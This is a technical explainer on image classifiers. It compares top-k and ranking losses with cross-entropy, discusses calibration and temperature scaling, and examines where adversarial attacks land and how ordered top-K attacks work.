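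Yang and Koyejo prove that, with at least three features and three classes, minimising cross-entropy can miss a linear classifier that has perfect top-2 accuracy, whereas the simple and repaired hinges find it. In one of their experiments, each class drew its points from five of 50 shared clusters. A linear model had 75.5% top-5 and 26.7% top-1 accuracy when trained with cross-entropy, compared with 88.0% and 14.9% when trained with the repaired hinge. But when every cluster had five classes of its own, cross-entropy was more accurate on both measures, with a top-5 accuracy of 91.4% against 80.1%. A conflict between top-1 and top-5 accuracy therefore requires both a simple model and classes that overlap in a pattern the model can't represent.

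### Results on real data

Lapin and colleagues tested linear classifiers on 11 datasets of images, text and other data, tuning each loss separately for each measure. Their top-k losses usually gave small gains. On ImageNet, the best top-5 accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 87.7% for cross-entropy. The truncated entropy's large advantage on the circle disappeared. On a set of printed letters, its top-5 version reached only 50.3% top-1 accuracy, compared with 75.3% for cross-entropy, even when tuned for top-1 accuracy. They concluded that cross-entropy was the safe choice.

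The table gives results for deep networks on CIFAR-100. In the noisy runs, Berrada and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random ones from the same group of five related classes. Mixup blends two training images, and Cutout masks a square of an image.

| Setting | Loss | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues, ResNet-18, Mixup | Cross-entropy | 76.76% | 92.89% |
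| | Top-5 transition | 74.26% | 94.07% |
| | Top-5 grouping | 57.66% | 92.52% |
| Sawada and colleagues, DenseNet-121, Cutout | Cross-entropy | 79.05% | 94.82% |
| | Top-5 transition | 71.92% | 94.38% |
| Berrada and colleagues, clean labels | Cross-entropy | 76.68% | 94.34% |
| | Smooth top-5 | 69.33% | 94.29% |
| Berrada and colleagues, 20% noise | Cross-entropy | 68.20% | 87.89% |
| | Smooth top-5 | 71.30% | 90.59% |
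| Berrada and colleagues, 80% noise | Cross-entropy | 35.53% | 74.80% |
| | Smooth top-5 | 55.85% | 79.32% |
| Petersen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 61.27% | 85.31% |
| | Top-5 only | 55.62% | 87.04% |
| | Equal mix of top-1 to top-5 | 61.89% | 86.94% |

On clean labels, every loss aimed only at the top five lowered top-1 accuracy and raised top-5 accuracy little or not at all. Sawada and colleagues found that for ResNet-18 with Mixup, cross-entropy had the best top-$k$ accuracy at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, and the transition loss did better than cross-entropy from $k = 3$. The losses were built for the top five, so a top-2 version might do better at $k = 2$, but Sawada and colleagues didn't test one on these images.

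Sawada and colleagues point out that the explanation from the circle doesn't fit these networks, because the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly. The trade-off appeared only on new images, and its cause is unknown.

With noisy labels, the smooth loss improved both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Some of the top-1 gain may be due to how Berrada and colleagues chose which version of the cross-entropy network to keep. They kept the one with the best top-5 accuracy on validation images, which may not have been the best for top-1. The smooth loss improved top-5 accuracy less when there was more training data. With 5% of ImageNet, it raised top-5 accuracy from 58.31% to 60.44%. With half the images, the gain was 0.30 points, and with all of them, cross-entropy was ahead by 0.06 points.

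Mixing values of $k$ seems to avoid most of the loss in top-1 accuracy. Petersen and colleagues' mixture raised top-1 accuracy by 0.62 points and top-5 by 1.63, averaged over two runs. However, their cross-entropy baseline was about 15 points below Sawada and colleagues' for the same type of network, so the gain might disappear with a better training recipe. When Petersen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large ImageNet model, an equal mix of top-1 and top-5 raised top-1 accuracy from 86.06% to 86.29% and top-5 from 97.80% to 97.97%. These averages are more reliable because they come from ten runs, but the improvements are tiny.

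Wang and colleagues, whose *Rank4Class* treats classification as a ranking problem, tried the pairwise logistic loss on every pair of the true class and a wrong one. The table shows the errors of two pretrained text networks, BERT and ELECTRA, on GoEmotions (short texts labelled with 28 emotions) and MIND (news articles in 18 categories).

| Data and network | Top-1 error, cross-entropy | Top-1 error, pairwise | Top-5 error, cross-entropy | Top-5 error, pairwise |
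|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, BERT | 41.00% | 41.79% | 13.35% | 12.00% |
| GoEmotions, ELECTRA | 38.45% | 39.78% | 10.45% | 8.80% |
| MIND, BERT | 30.90% | 31.21% | 6.15% | 5.25% |
| MIND, ELECTRA | 27.09% | 27.72% | 4.25% | 3.75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.74% | 23.64% | 6.90% | 6.80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 6.56% | 6.43% | 0.20% | 0.15% |

In all four text experiments, the pairwise loss raised top-5 accuracy but lowered top-1 accuracy. The slopes of the two losses with respect to the true logit may explain this. Cross-entropy's slope is at most 1 in size, however low the true class ranks. The pairwise loss adds up to 1 for every wrong class, so its slope can reach nearly 27 when the true class ranks last among 28. Training then focuses on examples where the true class ranks low, rather than on those where it is narrowly competing for first place.

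A loss based on a smoothed version of NDCG, a ranking metric that gives more weight to high positions, cut top-1 error with ELECTRA on both text datasets but raised it slightly with BERT. The gains on images are negligible. On CIFAR-10, top-5 errors fell by five out of 10,000 images, which *Rank4Class* reports as a 25% improvement.

### When cross-entropy is enough

These benchmark scores date from 2016 to 2022 and mostly come from older networks. Work on top-k losses has since moved partly to recommender systems, which choose a short list from very many items. *Talos* (2026) develops a loss for that setting and argues that earlier top-k losses work poorly with large item sets and with data that change over time. For image classifiers, the Plackett-Luce Distillation results of 2025 are more recent, but that method is not a top-k loss.

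Cross-entropy is probably good enough for getting the true class into the top two if the labels are mostly clean, the training set is large and the network can fit it. A top-k loss is worth trying when labels often confuse related classes, when there are few images per class, or when a linear layer on fixed features has to separate overlapping classes. Mixing in a top-1 term is a sensible precaution in all of these cases.

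Training a classifier to rank a particular wrong class second conflicts less, in principle, with first-place accuracy, because the desired order already has the true class first. The effect on top-1 accuracy depends on how strongly training enforces the rest of the order. A moderate weight on the lower places improved top-1 accuracy in Bassam and colleagues' distillation experiments, while strongly softened labels reduced it in Bertinetto and colleagues' tests on wildlife species.

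## What does a ranking loss do to calibration?

A network can put every class in the right place and still be badly calibrated, because the order of the logits doesn't fix their scale. The running example has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog, 2 for truck and 0 for ship. Multiplying all four by the same number gives these probabilities:

| Multiplier | Cat | Truck | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
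| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

The class order is the same in every row. If cat is the right answer for 64% of the photographs that get these logits, only the middle row is calibrated. The first row gives cat a probability barely above 25%, which is a random guess among four classes, and the last gives it a probability close to 1.

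### The cost of an order that contradicts the data

Exact probabilities, on the other hand, do fix the order. Suppose that people label a certain kind of image cat 60% of the time, dog 30% and truck 10%, and that a designer wants truck to come second. Among all predictions that don't rank dog above truck, the one with the lowest expected cross-entropy is 0.6 for cat and 0.2 each for dog and truck. Its extra cost over the true probabilities is

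$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.052$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That buys only a tie. Giving truck 0.3 and dog 0.1, so that truck is clearly second, costs 0.220.

If two classes have true probabilities $a$ and $b$, predicting a tie between them raises the expected cross-entropy by roughly $(a-b)^2/(2(a+b))$. With dog at 0.21 and truck at 0.19, the increase is 0.0005, so a designer can reorder near-ties with very little increase in loss.

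The usual ECE wouldn't detect any of this. In all three predictions, cat has a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so the ECE is zero. The errors are in the lower-ranked classes, where dog gets a probability of 0.2 or 0.1 but is the label 30% of the time. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that forcing a second choice hasn't harmed calibration.

Calibration, however, applies to groups of images. If half the images have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other half have 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, a network that predicts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, though less informative than it could be. An imposed order conflicts with calibration when it contradicts the average label frequencies of the images that receive the same prediction.

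### Why the gaps keep growing

A target order that agrees with the data can still harm calibration. If every cat image has the target order cat, dog, truck, ship, no finite logits minimize the Plackett-Luce loss. As in the earlier example, doubling logits that are already in that order lowers the loss from 1.161 to 0.415, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.055. After both doublings, cat's probability has risen from 0.644 to 0.982, and dog's is about 55 times truck's, although the target specifies only that dog comes before truck.

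Statisticians who fit this model to real rankings run into the same problem. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) gives the condition for a finite solution. When the data contain no ties, every item must beat every other item, either directly or through a chain of wins. An item that always wins fails this condition, and its best score is plus infinity. In the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, four drivers came last in every race they entered, so the standard method couldn't fit all the drivers. Turner and colleagues fix this by giving every item half a win and half a loss against an imaginary opponent, which pulls the scores together. A penalty on large weights probably has a similar effect in a network.

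The trouble comes more from the fixed target than from the formula, because a single order lacks the information about scale that varying orders provide. If dog ranks above truck in 75% of the target orders, the best gap between their logits, considering only that pair, is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, and a wider gap raises the loss. When the orders vary as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, the ideal minimiser gives each class its true probability of coming first.

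Cross-entropy on single labels has the same weakness. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if a network classifies every example in a set correctly, multiplying all its logits by a larger number always lowers the average cross-entropy. If it misclassifies even one example, some finite multiplier minimizes the loss. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described the practical effect in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that after a network has fitted nearly all its training images, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images rose.

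Other losses can cause overconfidence too, but the Plackett-Luce loss also encourages wider gaps between the logits of the wrong classes.

### One kind of image, two losses

In *TreemapMix*, from October 2026, Bassam and colleagues make the most direct comparison of order and probability as training targets. They build each training image from several photographs of different classes:

1. They draw random weights that add up to 1, one for each photograph.
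2. They divide the canvas into rectangles whose areas match the weights, and resize each photograph to fit its rectangle.
3. They repeat this with the photographs moved round, until each has filled every rectangle once. A group of four photographs therefore gives four composed images, and the training set stays the same size.

The areas can then serve as target probabilities for cross-entropy, or as a target order for the weighted Plackett-Luce loss, with the largest photograph first. The order is worth trying because area is an imperfect measure of content. A large rectangle may be mostly background, and a small one may hold the most recognisable part of an object.

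Suppose cat fills 60% of the canvas, dog 30% and truck 10%. The table shows the losses for three predictions. The mixed loss is $\beta$ times the probability-matching loss plus $1-\beta$ times the ranking loss, with $\beta = 0.5$ as in the experiments.

| Prediction (cat, dog, truck) | Probability matching | Ranking | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.898 | 0.393 | 0.645 |
| 0.750, 0.214, 0.036 | 0.968 | 0.219 | 0.593 |
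| 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 1.019 | 0.179 | 0.599 |

The first prediction matches the areas, so it is optimal for probability matching. Doubling its logits gives the third prediction, which has a lower ranking loss. The mixed loss does have a finite minimum, at the second prediction, which is still more confident than the areas justify.

Bassam and colleagues trained four sizes of vision transformer, a common type of image network, on ImageNet for 110 passes through the data. They ran each setting with three random seeds and compared their loss functions with 13 other training set-ups, most of which mix images. ECE is in percentage points.

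| | ViT-Wee | ViT-Little | ViT-Medium | ViT-Betwixt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, ranking | 78.01% | 80.12% | 81.05% | 81.69% |
| Top-1, probability matching | 77.48% | 79.60% | 80.55% | 81.22% |
| Top-1, mixed loss | 77.65% | 79.68% | 80.75% | 81.30% |
| Top-1, best of the other 13 | 77.94% | 79.53% | 80.53% | 81.44% |
| ECE, ranking | 5.63 | 6.35 | 6.45 | 6.96 |
| ECE, probability matching | 1.04 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
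| ECE, mixed loss | 2.63 | 3.54 | 3.78 | 4.26 |
| ECE, lowest of the other 13 | 3.11 | 4.43 | 4.29 | 4.42 |
| ECE, no mixing of images | 6.29 | 5.19 | 5.53 | 5.17 |

Ranking had the highest accuracy on all four networks, and probability matching had the lowest ECE. Ranking was about 0.5 points more accurate than probability matching, but its ECE was about 4.5 points higher. On the smallest network, ranking's accuracy was 0.07 points above that of the next best method, well within the variation between seeds.

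The two versions also differed in the number of photographs per image, six for ranking and four for probability matching, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Comparing the mixed loss with probability matching is cleaner because both used four. The mixed loss raised the ECE by 1.6 to 2.0 points and accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.20 points. The ranking term therefore seems to worsen calibration, while its benefit to accuracy is less certain. In a separate single-seed sweep, the number of photographs mattered less than how unequal their areas were.

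Ranking was poorly calibrated compared with probability matching, but its ECE was close to that of training without any mixing, better on one network and worse on three. Probability matching also did better on test cross-entropy (0.714 against 0.766 on the largest network), which reflects both accuracy and calibration, but ranking beat the other 13 methods on every network.

The other experiments mostly repeat this pattern, with some exceptions:

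- On CIFAR-100, ranking's ECE was about 10 to 11 points, compared with 3 to 4 for training without mixing and under 2 for probability matching. Ranking had the best accuracy on three of the four networks.
- After 320 passes through ImageNet instead of 110, ranking's ECE was higher on both networks tested, at 6.94 and 7.44, while the ECE of training without mixing had fallen to 3.89 and 3.39.
- On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have over a thousand images and others only five, probability matching lost its advantage over the other methods. On the smallest network its ECE was 10.65, compared with 17.90 for ranking and 0.58 for a standard combination of two older mixing methods.

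Bassam and colleagues also checked whether the logits followed the order of the photographs' areas, which is a closer measure of control over the order than accuracy. They tested the largest network on 500 new composed images for each number of photographs from three to six. They counted how often the logits of two classes were in the same order as their areas and how often the largest photograph's class had the highest logit, and they computed Spearman's correlation between the two orders. The ranking version did best on all three measures, though they plot the results without giving the numbers in the text.

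All three measures consider only the classes present in the image. An image of a cat, a dog and a truck can therefore get a perfect score even if an absent class, such as ship, has the second-highest logit. None of the measures isolates second place, and results on composed images may not hold for ordinary photographs. Part of the agreement comes simply from training on composed images. RICAP, an older method that combines four photographs and uses their areas as probabilities, ranked the largest photograph first more often than *TreemapMix*'s own probability-matching version did.

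A loss can also rank images instead of classes, with the opposite effect on calibration. *RankMixup* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to be more confident on an original image than on a blend of two, and more confident on light blends than on heavy ones. This lowered the ECE on ImageNet from 9.10 to 3.93 and raised accuracy from 73.96% to 74.86%. The ranking acts directly on confidence, which ECE compares with accuracy, and does not constrain which class comes second.

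### Repairing confidence after training

A model's confidence can change without changing the order of its logits, so it can take less work to train for the order first and correct the probabilities later. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling a standard tool for this correction in neural networks. It divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax, as in distillation. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The usual procedure is to freeze the network and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples it didn't train on.

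Mattei and Loureiro show that the best $T$ is easy to find, because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$. At the best $T$, the average cross-entropy equals the value expected under the network's own probabilities. The only difficulty arises when the network makes no mistakes on the set used to fit $T$. The best $T$ is then zero, which means complete certainty. This can happen by luck on a small set, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing $T$ below 1.

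Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, can correct much of a network's miscalibration. In one of Noh and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, raising the gap they required between original and blended images from 2 to 5 increased the ECE from 1.01 to 13.13, mostly through underconfidence. After temperature scaling, the larger gap gave the lower ECE, 0.48 compared with 0.84. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling alone cut the ECE of a network trained with cross-entropy from 13.59 to 2.93.

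Bassam and colleagues don't report ECE after temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter and might remove much of ranking's disadvantage. ECE also doesn't show whether the ranking version was over- or underconfident, since it averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy and ignores the direction.

Research on search engines offers some support for training for order first and recalibrating afterwards. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) points out that adding a ranking loss to a probability loss can create a trade-off between ranking and calibration, and proposes a pair of losses meant to be compatible. *MLPlatt* (2026) compared that combined loss with the two-step method on data from the online marketplace Allegro. Ranking quality was similar, but the combined loss had a much larger calibration error.

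A single temperature scales all the gaps between logits by the same factor. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the right gaps are 0.69 between first and second and 1.10 between second and third. If a network's gaps are both ten times too wide, $T = 10$ corrects them. But if its logits are 5, 1 and 0, correcting the first gap requires $T = 5.8$ and correcting the second requires $T = 0.91$. A ranking loss that weights the places differently could easily produce such uneven gaps.

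Fixing them requires a more flexible correction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted class, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities. Anything more flexible has to be nonlinear. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020) describe all the continuous corrections that keep the whole order in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*. Each one works as follows:

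1. Sort the logits.
2. Replace each gap between neighbours with a new one, which must be positive unless the two were tied.
3. Choose a value for the lowest class, add the gaps from the bottom up, and give each class its new logit.

For the logits 5, 1 and 0, new gaps of 0.69 and 1.10 give logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which produce the right probabilities and keep the original order. A small network learns the new gaps from held-out examples and can set them differently for different logits. Keeping the order also keeps top-k accuracy the same for every $k$. Rahimi and colleagues report better calibration than temperature scaling on several measures. The flexibility makes overfitting more likely when the held-out set is small, so they also offer restricted versions, such as one that applies the same increasing function to every logit.

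### What recalibration cannot repair

These corrections use only the logits, so they cannot separate two cat photographs with identical logits, even if people would call one a cat 90% of the time and the other 60%. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) notes that in several experiments, changes to training, such as data augmentation, worked better than temperature scaling alone. It examines when temperature scaling must fail while such changes succeed.

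A single temperature also can't correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about trucks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the need to refit $T$ when the data change. Noh and colleagues cite evidence that corrections fitted after training do poorly on data unlike the examples used to fit them.

An order-preserving correction also cannot undo an order that training has forced against the data. Suppose a ranking loss has put truck above dog on images whose true probabilities are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The correction can bring the prediction arbitrarily close to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the expected log loss stays at least 0.052 nats above its minimum. Matrix scaling, a linear correction that can mix the logits of different classes, could restore the true probabilities, but only by moving dog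 back to second place.

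## Does the second-ranked class decide where an adversarial attack lands?

The second-ranked class on the original photograph is often a good guess at where an attack will land, but the attack can end in another class. The second-ranked class needs the smallest change in logits to take first place. However, attackers change pixels, and the same change in pixels can move one logit much more than another, so a lower-ranked class can sometimes take first place with a smaller change to the photograph.

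### Second place at the boundary

When an attacker changes an image gradually, the class that overtakes the original prediction is normally ranked second just before it does so. Suppose an attacker alters a cat photograph until the network predicts truck. Logits change continuously with the pixels, so the truck logit must equal the cat logit before exceeding it. Unless a third class ties with them at that point, every other logit is lower by some definite amount. Just before the tie, truck is therefore slightly below cat and already above every other class.

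Most attack programs change the image in discrete steps, but the argument still applies because one can blend gradually from the original image to the attacked one and track the predictions along the way.

The class ranked second on the original image may not be the one the attack lands in. For example, if classes A, B and C have logits of 5, 4 and 3, and each step of an attack raises B by 0.5 and C by 3 while leaving A unchanged, C overtakes both A and B after one step.

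| Steps | A | B | C | Class order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 0.4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | A, then B and C tied |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.5 | A, C, B |
| 0.67 | 5 | 4.33 | 5 | A and C tied, then B |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | C, A, B |

C takes first place after about 0.67 steps, whereas B would need 2 steps to catch A. C is second just before it wins, as it must be by continuity, but it only reaches second place after 0.4 steps.

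### Gap divided by rate of change

If a class's logit starts $g$ below the predicted class's and closes the gap at a rate $r$, it catches up after $g/r$ steps, where $r$ is the rise in its own logit per step minus any rise in the predicted class's. B takes 1/0.5 = 2 steps and C takes 2/3 of a step. If the attack also lowered A's logit by 1 per step, B would take 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 steps and C would take 2/4 = 0.5, so C would still catch up first.

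Attackers can also choose the direction in which they change the image, and the best direction depends on the target. In a linear classifier, where each logit is $s_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for an input $x$, the smallest change that brings class $j$ level with the predicted class $c$ has length

$$d_j = \frac{s_c - s_j}{\|w_j - w_c\|}$$

The easiest target is the class with the smallest $d_j$. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the numerator as the distance to cover and the denominator as the speed. This formula measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the limit instead applies to each pixel's change separately, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

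For a neural network, the slopes of the logits with respect to the pixels replace the weights in the formula. The formula is then an approximation, because the slopes change as the pixels change. When Melamed and colleagues measured this on networks trained to resist attacks, the slopes hardly changed under small random alterations to the image but changed noticeably under alterations in the directions that attacks use.

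Doubling every logit doubles both the gaps and the slopes, so it leaves these distances unchanged. A ranking loss acts on the logits of the training images and doesn't directly constrain the slopes, so two networks can give a photograph identical logits and still differ in which class is easiest to reach. Slopes matter most when the wrong classes are nearly tied, as they are after neural collapse. In the earlier example, dog was 3.99 below cat and ship was 4.00 below, so ship would overtake cat first if it closed its gap 0.3% faster than dog.

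Logit gaps alone can be a misleading guide to robustness. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks had much smaller logit gaps, many of them close to zero, yet their robust accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 0% for the standard ones. Their logits must therefore change much less for a given change to the image. Within the adversarially trained networks, though, images with large gaps were much more likely to withstand an attack.

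The ratio also helps to choose which classes to target. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, aims some of its attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues instead compute the ratio for 100 high-ranking classes and attack the nine with the smallest values. In some of their ImageNet examples, an attack aimed at the second-ranked class failed, while one aimed at the class ranked 18th or 52nd succeeded.

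Such photographs are rare. Across nine robust networks, the method lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On ImageNet, the difference was one to three of the 5,000 test images per network. The nine highest wrong logits therefore nearly always include a class that an attack can reach, if there is one. For one network, the researchers also sorted the classes by logit and by the ratio, and plotted where the targets of successful attacks ranked in each list. The successes were more concentrated at the top of the list sorted by the ratio.

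### What a guarantee would require

If a designer wants every successful attack on a cat photograph to make the classifier answer "dog", then "dog" must rank second on every image within the attacker's reach where "cat" ranks first. Getting the order right on the original photograph, or even on a large sample of altered ones, isn't enough, because the attacker can search for an exception.

Even this condition covers only the first change of prediction. After dog becomes the top-ranked class, truck may overtake it as the attack continues, and the attacker can use that later image instead.

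A stronger condition closes this gap. If cat and dog are the top two classes, in either order, at every image within reach, then any error has to be dog, however far the attack continues within its limit. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, call this top-2 robustness and give a way to certify it. Let $K_{ji}$ be an upper bound on how fast the difference between logits $j$ and $i$ can change per unit of change in the image. The top two classes stay the same within a radius $\epsilon$ if

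$$\frac{s_j - s_i}{K_{ji}} > \epsilon$$

for each class $j$ in the top two and each class $i$ outside it. This is again a gap divided by a rate, but here the rate is the worst case over all images instead of the slope at one of them.

Suppose the logits are cat 5, dog 4.5 and truck 1, and an attack within the allowed radius can change the difference between any two logits by at most 1. Dog could overtake cat, but truck can't overtake either, so dog is the only possible error. If the logits are instead 5, 3 and 2.5, cat stays first, but truck could overtake dog for second place. Leino and Fredrikson use a similar case to show that robustness of the top class doesn't imply robustness of the top two.

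They also let designers list which classes may be confused with each other, such as highways and pastures in satellite images. Their network then gives a prediction only if it can certify that an attack can't move it outside a permitted group. With cat and dog as a group, this comes close to choosing where attacks may land. The network sometimes gives no prediction when one would have been safe, because the method multiplies together a bound for each layer, and the product can be far above the true rate at which the network's outputs change.

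### Where attacks land in practice

The most direct measurement of where attacks land comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*. They attacked test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, raising the permitted change in small increments. At each increment, they took the images that had just begun to fool the network and checked how it had ranked the newly predicted class on the original image. Because they counted only new successes, they came close to measuring the first change of prediction.

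On CIFAR-10, most of these images went to the class that had originally ranked second. CIFAR-100 showed a similar trend. As the permitted change grew, an attack that changes the image in one large step sent more images to the classes originally ranked third to fifth. Li and colleagues suspect that the large step overshoots the boundary. On CIFAR-10, an attack that takes many small steps still sent most images to the second-ranked class. Li and colleagues show the shares in bar charts and don't give the numbers in the text.

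Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their measurements. They argue that a small change in the image can produce only a limited change in the output, and that the smallest output change that causes an error swaps the top two classes. But class scores can share an upper limit on how fast they change and still change at different rates. In the example with A, B and C, a limit of 3 per step applies to both competing classes, and only C reaches it. The paper uses the finding to motivate a loss that widens the gap between the true class and competing classes.

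ImageNet is a harder test because it has 1,000 classes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on one network and kept the 289,244 cases in which an example also fooled a second network. In 59.6% of these cases, the second network's wrong prediction had been among its top three classes for the original photograph, and in 71.1% it had been among its top five. The true class was one of those five, so 71.1% of the errors fell on four of the 999 wrong classes for each photograph, compared with 0.4% if errors were random.

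The attacks used only the first network, so the attacker couldn't have aimed at the second network's own second-ranked class. The results table starts at the top three classes, so it doesn't give the share for the second-ranked class alone. The permitted changes were also fairly large, so an attack could continue past the point where the prediction first changed.

Part of this pattern depends on the class rather than the individual image. Seguin and colleagues averaged the logits of all correctly classified images in each class, which gave one order per class. That order strongly predicted which wrong classes the network would choose, on both ordinary and attacked images. Standard networks often misclassified images as the class ranked second in the average order, while adversarially trained networks spread their errors over slightly more classes. The average can't show whether an attack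 on a particular cat photograph will make the network choose dog or truck.

Adversarially trained networks also agreed with one another about the highest-ranked classes for the same image far more than they agreed with standard networks. The measure combines several ranks, so it doesn't isolate the second, but the result suggests that a standard network's second choice is a poor predictor of where an attack on an adversarially trained one will land.

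In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 robust networks on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, and averaged the resulting errors. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| True class | Errors per 1,000 images | Most common error | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 362 | Ship, 45% | Bird, 17% |
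| Car | 225 | Truck, 60% | Ship, 16% |
| Bird | 596 | Deer, 31% | Frog, 24% |
| Cat | 725 | Dog, 34% | Frog, 23% |
| Deer | 651 | Frog, 31% | Bird, 23% |
| Dog | 549 | Cat, 44% | Frog, 14% |
| Frog | 403 | Deer, 40% | Cat, 23% |
| Horse | 317 | Deer, 34% | Dog, 17% |
| Ship | 279 | Plane, 38% | Truck, 19% |
| Truck | 295 | Car, 43% | Ship, 20% |

Guessing the most common wrong class for each true class would correctly predict 38% of the errors, against 11% for a random guess among the nine wrong classes. Allowing two guesses raises this to 58%. The errors are concentrated, but a fixed second choice for each class would miss most of them. These figures are averages across networks, so an individual network may be more predictable. The counts also appear to include images that the networks got wrong before any attack.

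Some of the concentration comes from the attack itself. Schwinn and colleagues built an attack that adds random noise to the logits as it searches. The noise pushes the search towards a wider range of classes, so it can find errors that a search drawn towards the usual classes would miss. On one network, adding the noise reduced robust accuracy from 18.1% to 7.5%. The complete method, which also rescales the logits, beat the best of three existing alternatives on all 19 networks, though by one percentage point or less on 16 of them.

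### Attacks that impose a whole order

In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker chooses K classes and their order, then looks for a small change to the image that makes the network rank those classes as its top K in that order. Zhang and Wu (2019) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*. The attacker needs full access to the network's weights.

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) extended these attacks to 20 classes. The method finds the nearest feature vector whose logits have the desired order, changes the image to move its features toward that vector, and repeats. For one photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, a network's original top 20 included frilled lizard, common iguana and alligator lizard. The attack replaced that top 20 with a random list that began with sea cucumber, barrow and odometer.

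The table shows average results for random lists on two standard ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B. The size is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over successful attacks.

| Classes in the list | ResNet-50 success | Size | ViT-B success | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.014 | 98.8% | 0.017 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.028 | 75.3% | 0.026 |
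| 10 | 99.8% | 0.056 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| 20 | 25.5% | 0.094 | 59.6% | 0.084 |

The computing budgets differ between rows, which may be why ViT-B did better with ten classes than with five. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu have since reached 30 classes in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (2025), using a method that works directly on the image. They cite 0.031 as the usual threshold for a change too small to see. The five-class attacks in the table meet that threshold, but the 10- and 20-class attacks are too large. Controlling only the top two places should be easier still, since any attack that sets the top five also sets the top two.

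Zhang and Wu found that classes with low scores on the clean image were harder for an attack to reach. With enough computation, though, their attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on every image, even for the hardest single target. The change it needed had an average length of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for the easiest target. In an undefended network, then, the hardest class to reach may be only about one and a half times as far away as the easiest.

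The order of logits learned from clean images therefore describes how the network behaves when it isn't attacked, and an attacker with access to the weights can probably replace it with a different order. These experiments used ordinary pretrained networks, so they don't show how well the order would resist an attack in a network trained adversarially or with a ranking loss.

The second choice may be easier to corrupt than the first. If an attack changes a prediction directly from cat to truck, then by the continuity argument a slightly smaller change leaves cat first and puts truck second. A person who checks only the top prediction wouldn't notice that the attacker had chosen the second. Ordered top-K attacks don't test this case because they leave the true class out of the list.

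## Does shaping the order make a classifier more robust?

Adversarially trained networks rank the wrong classes differently from standard networks, and their robustness seems to depend partly on that order. When researchers scramble the order in a robust network's logits before using them to train a student network, the student loses most or all of its robustness. The evidence that learning the right order would make a network robust is much weaker.

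### How to measure robustness

Robust accuracy is measured with an attack, which searches for a change to each image, within a fixed limit, that makes the network err. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. If the search fails, the image counts as robustly classified, even if a better search would have succeeded, so a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy.

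The most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Adversarial training usually uses PGD too, and networks can overfit to the attack they train on. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) therefore recommends measuring robustness with a combination of strong attacks.

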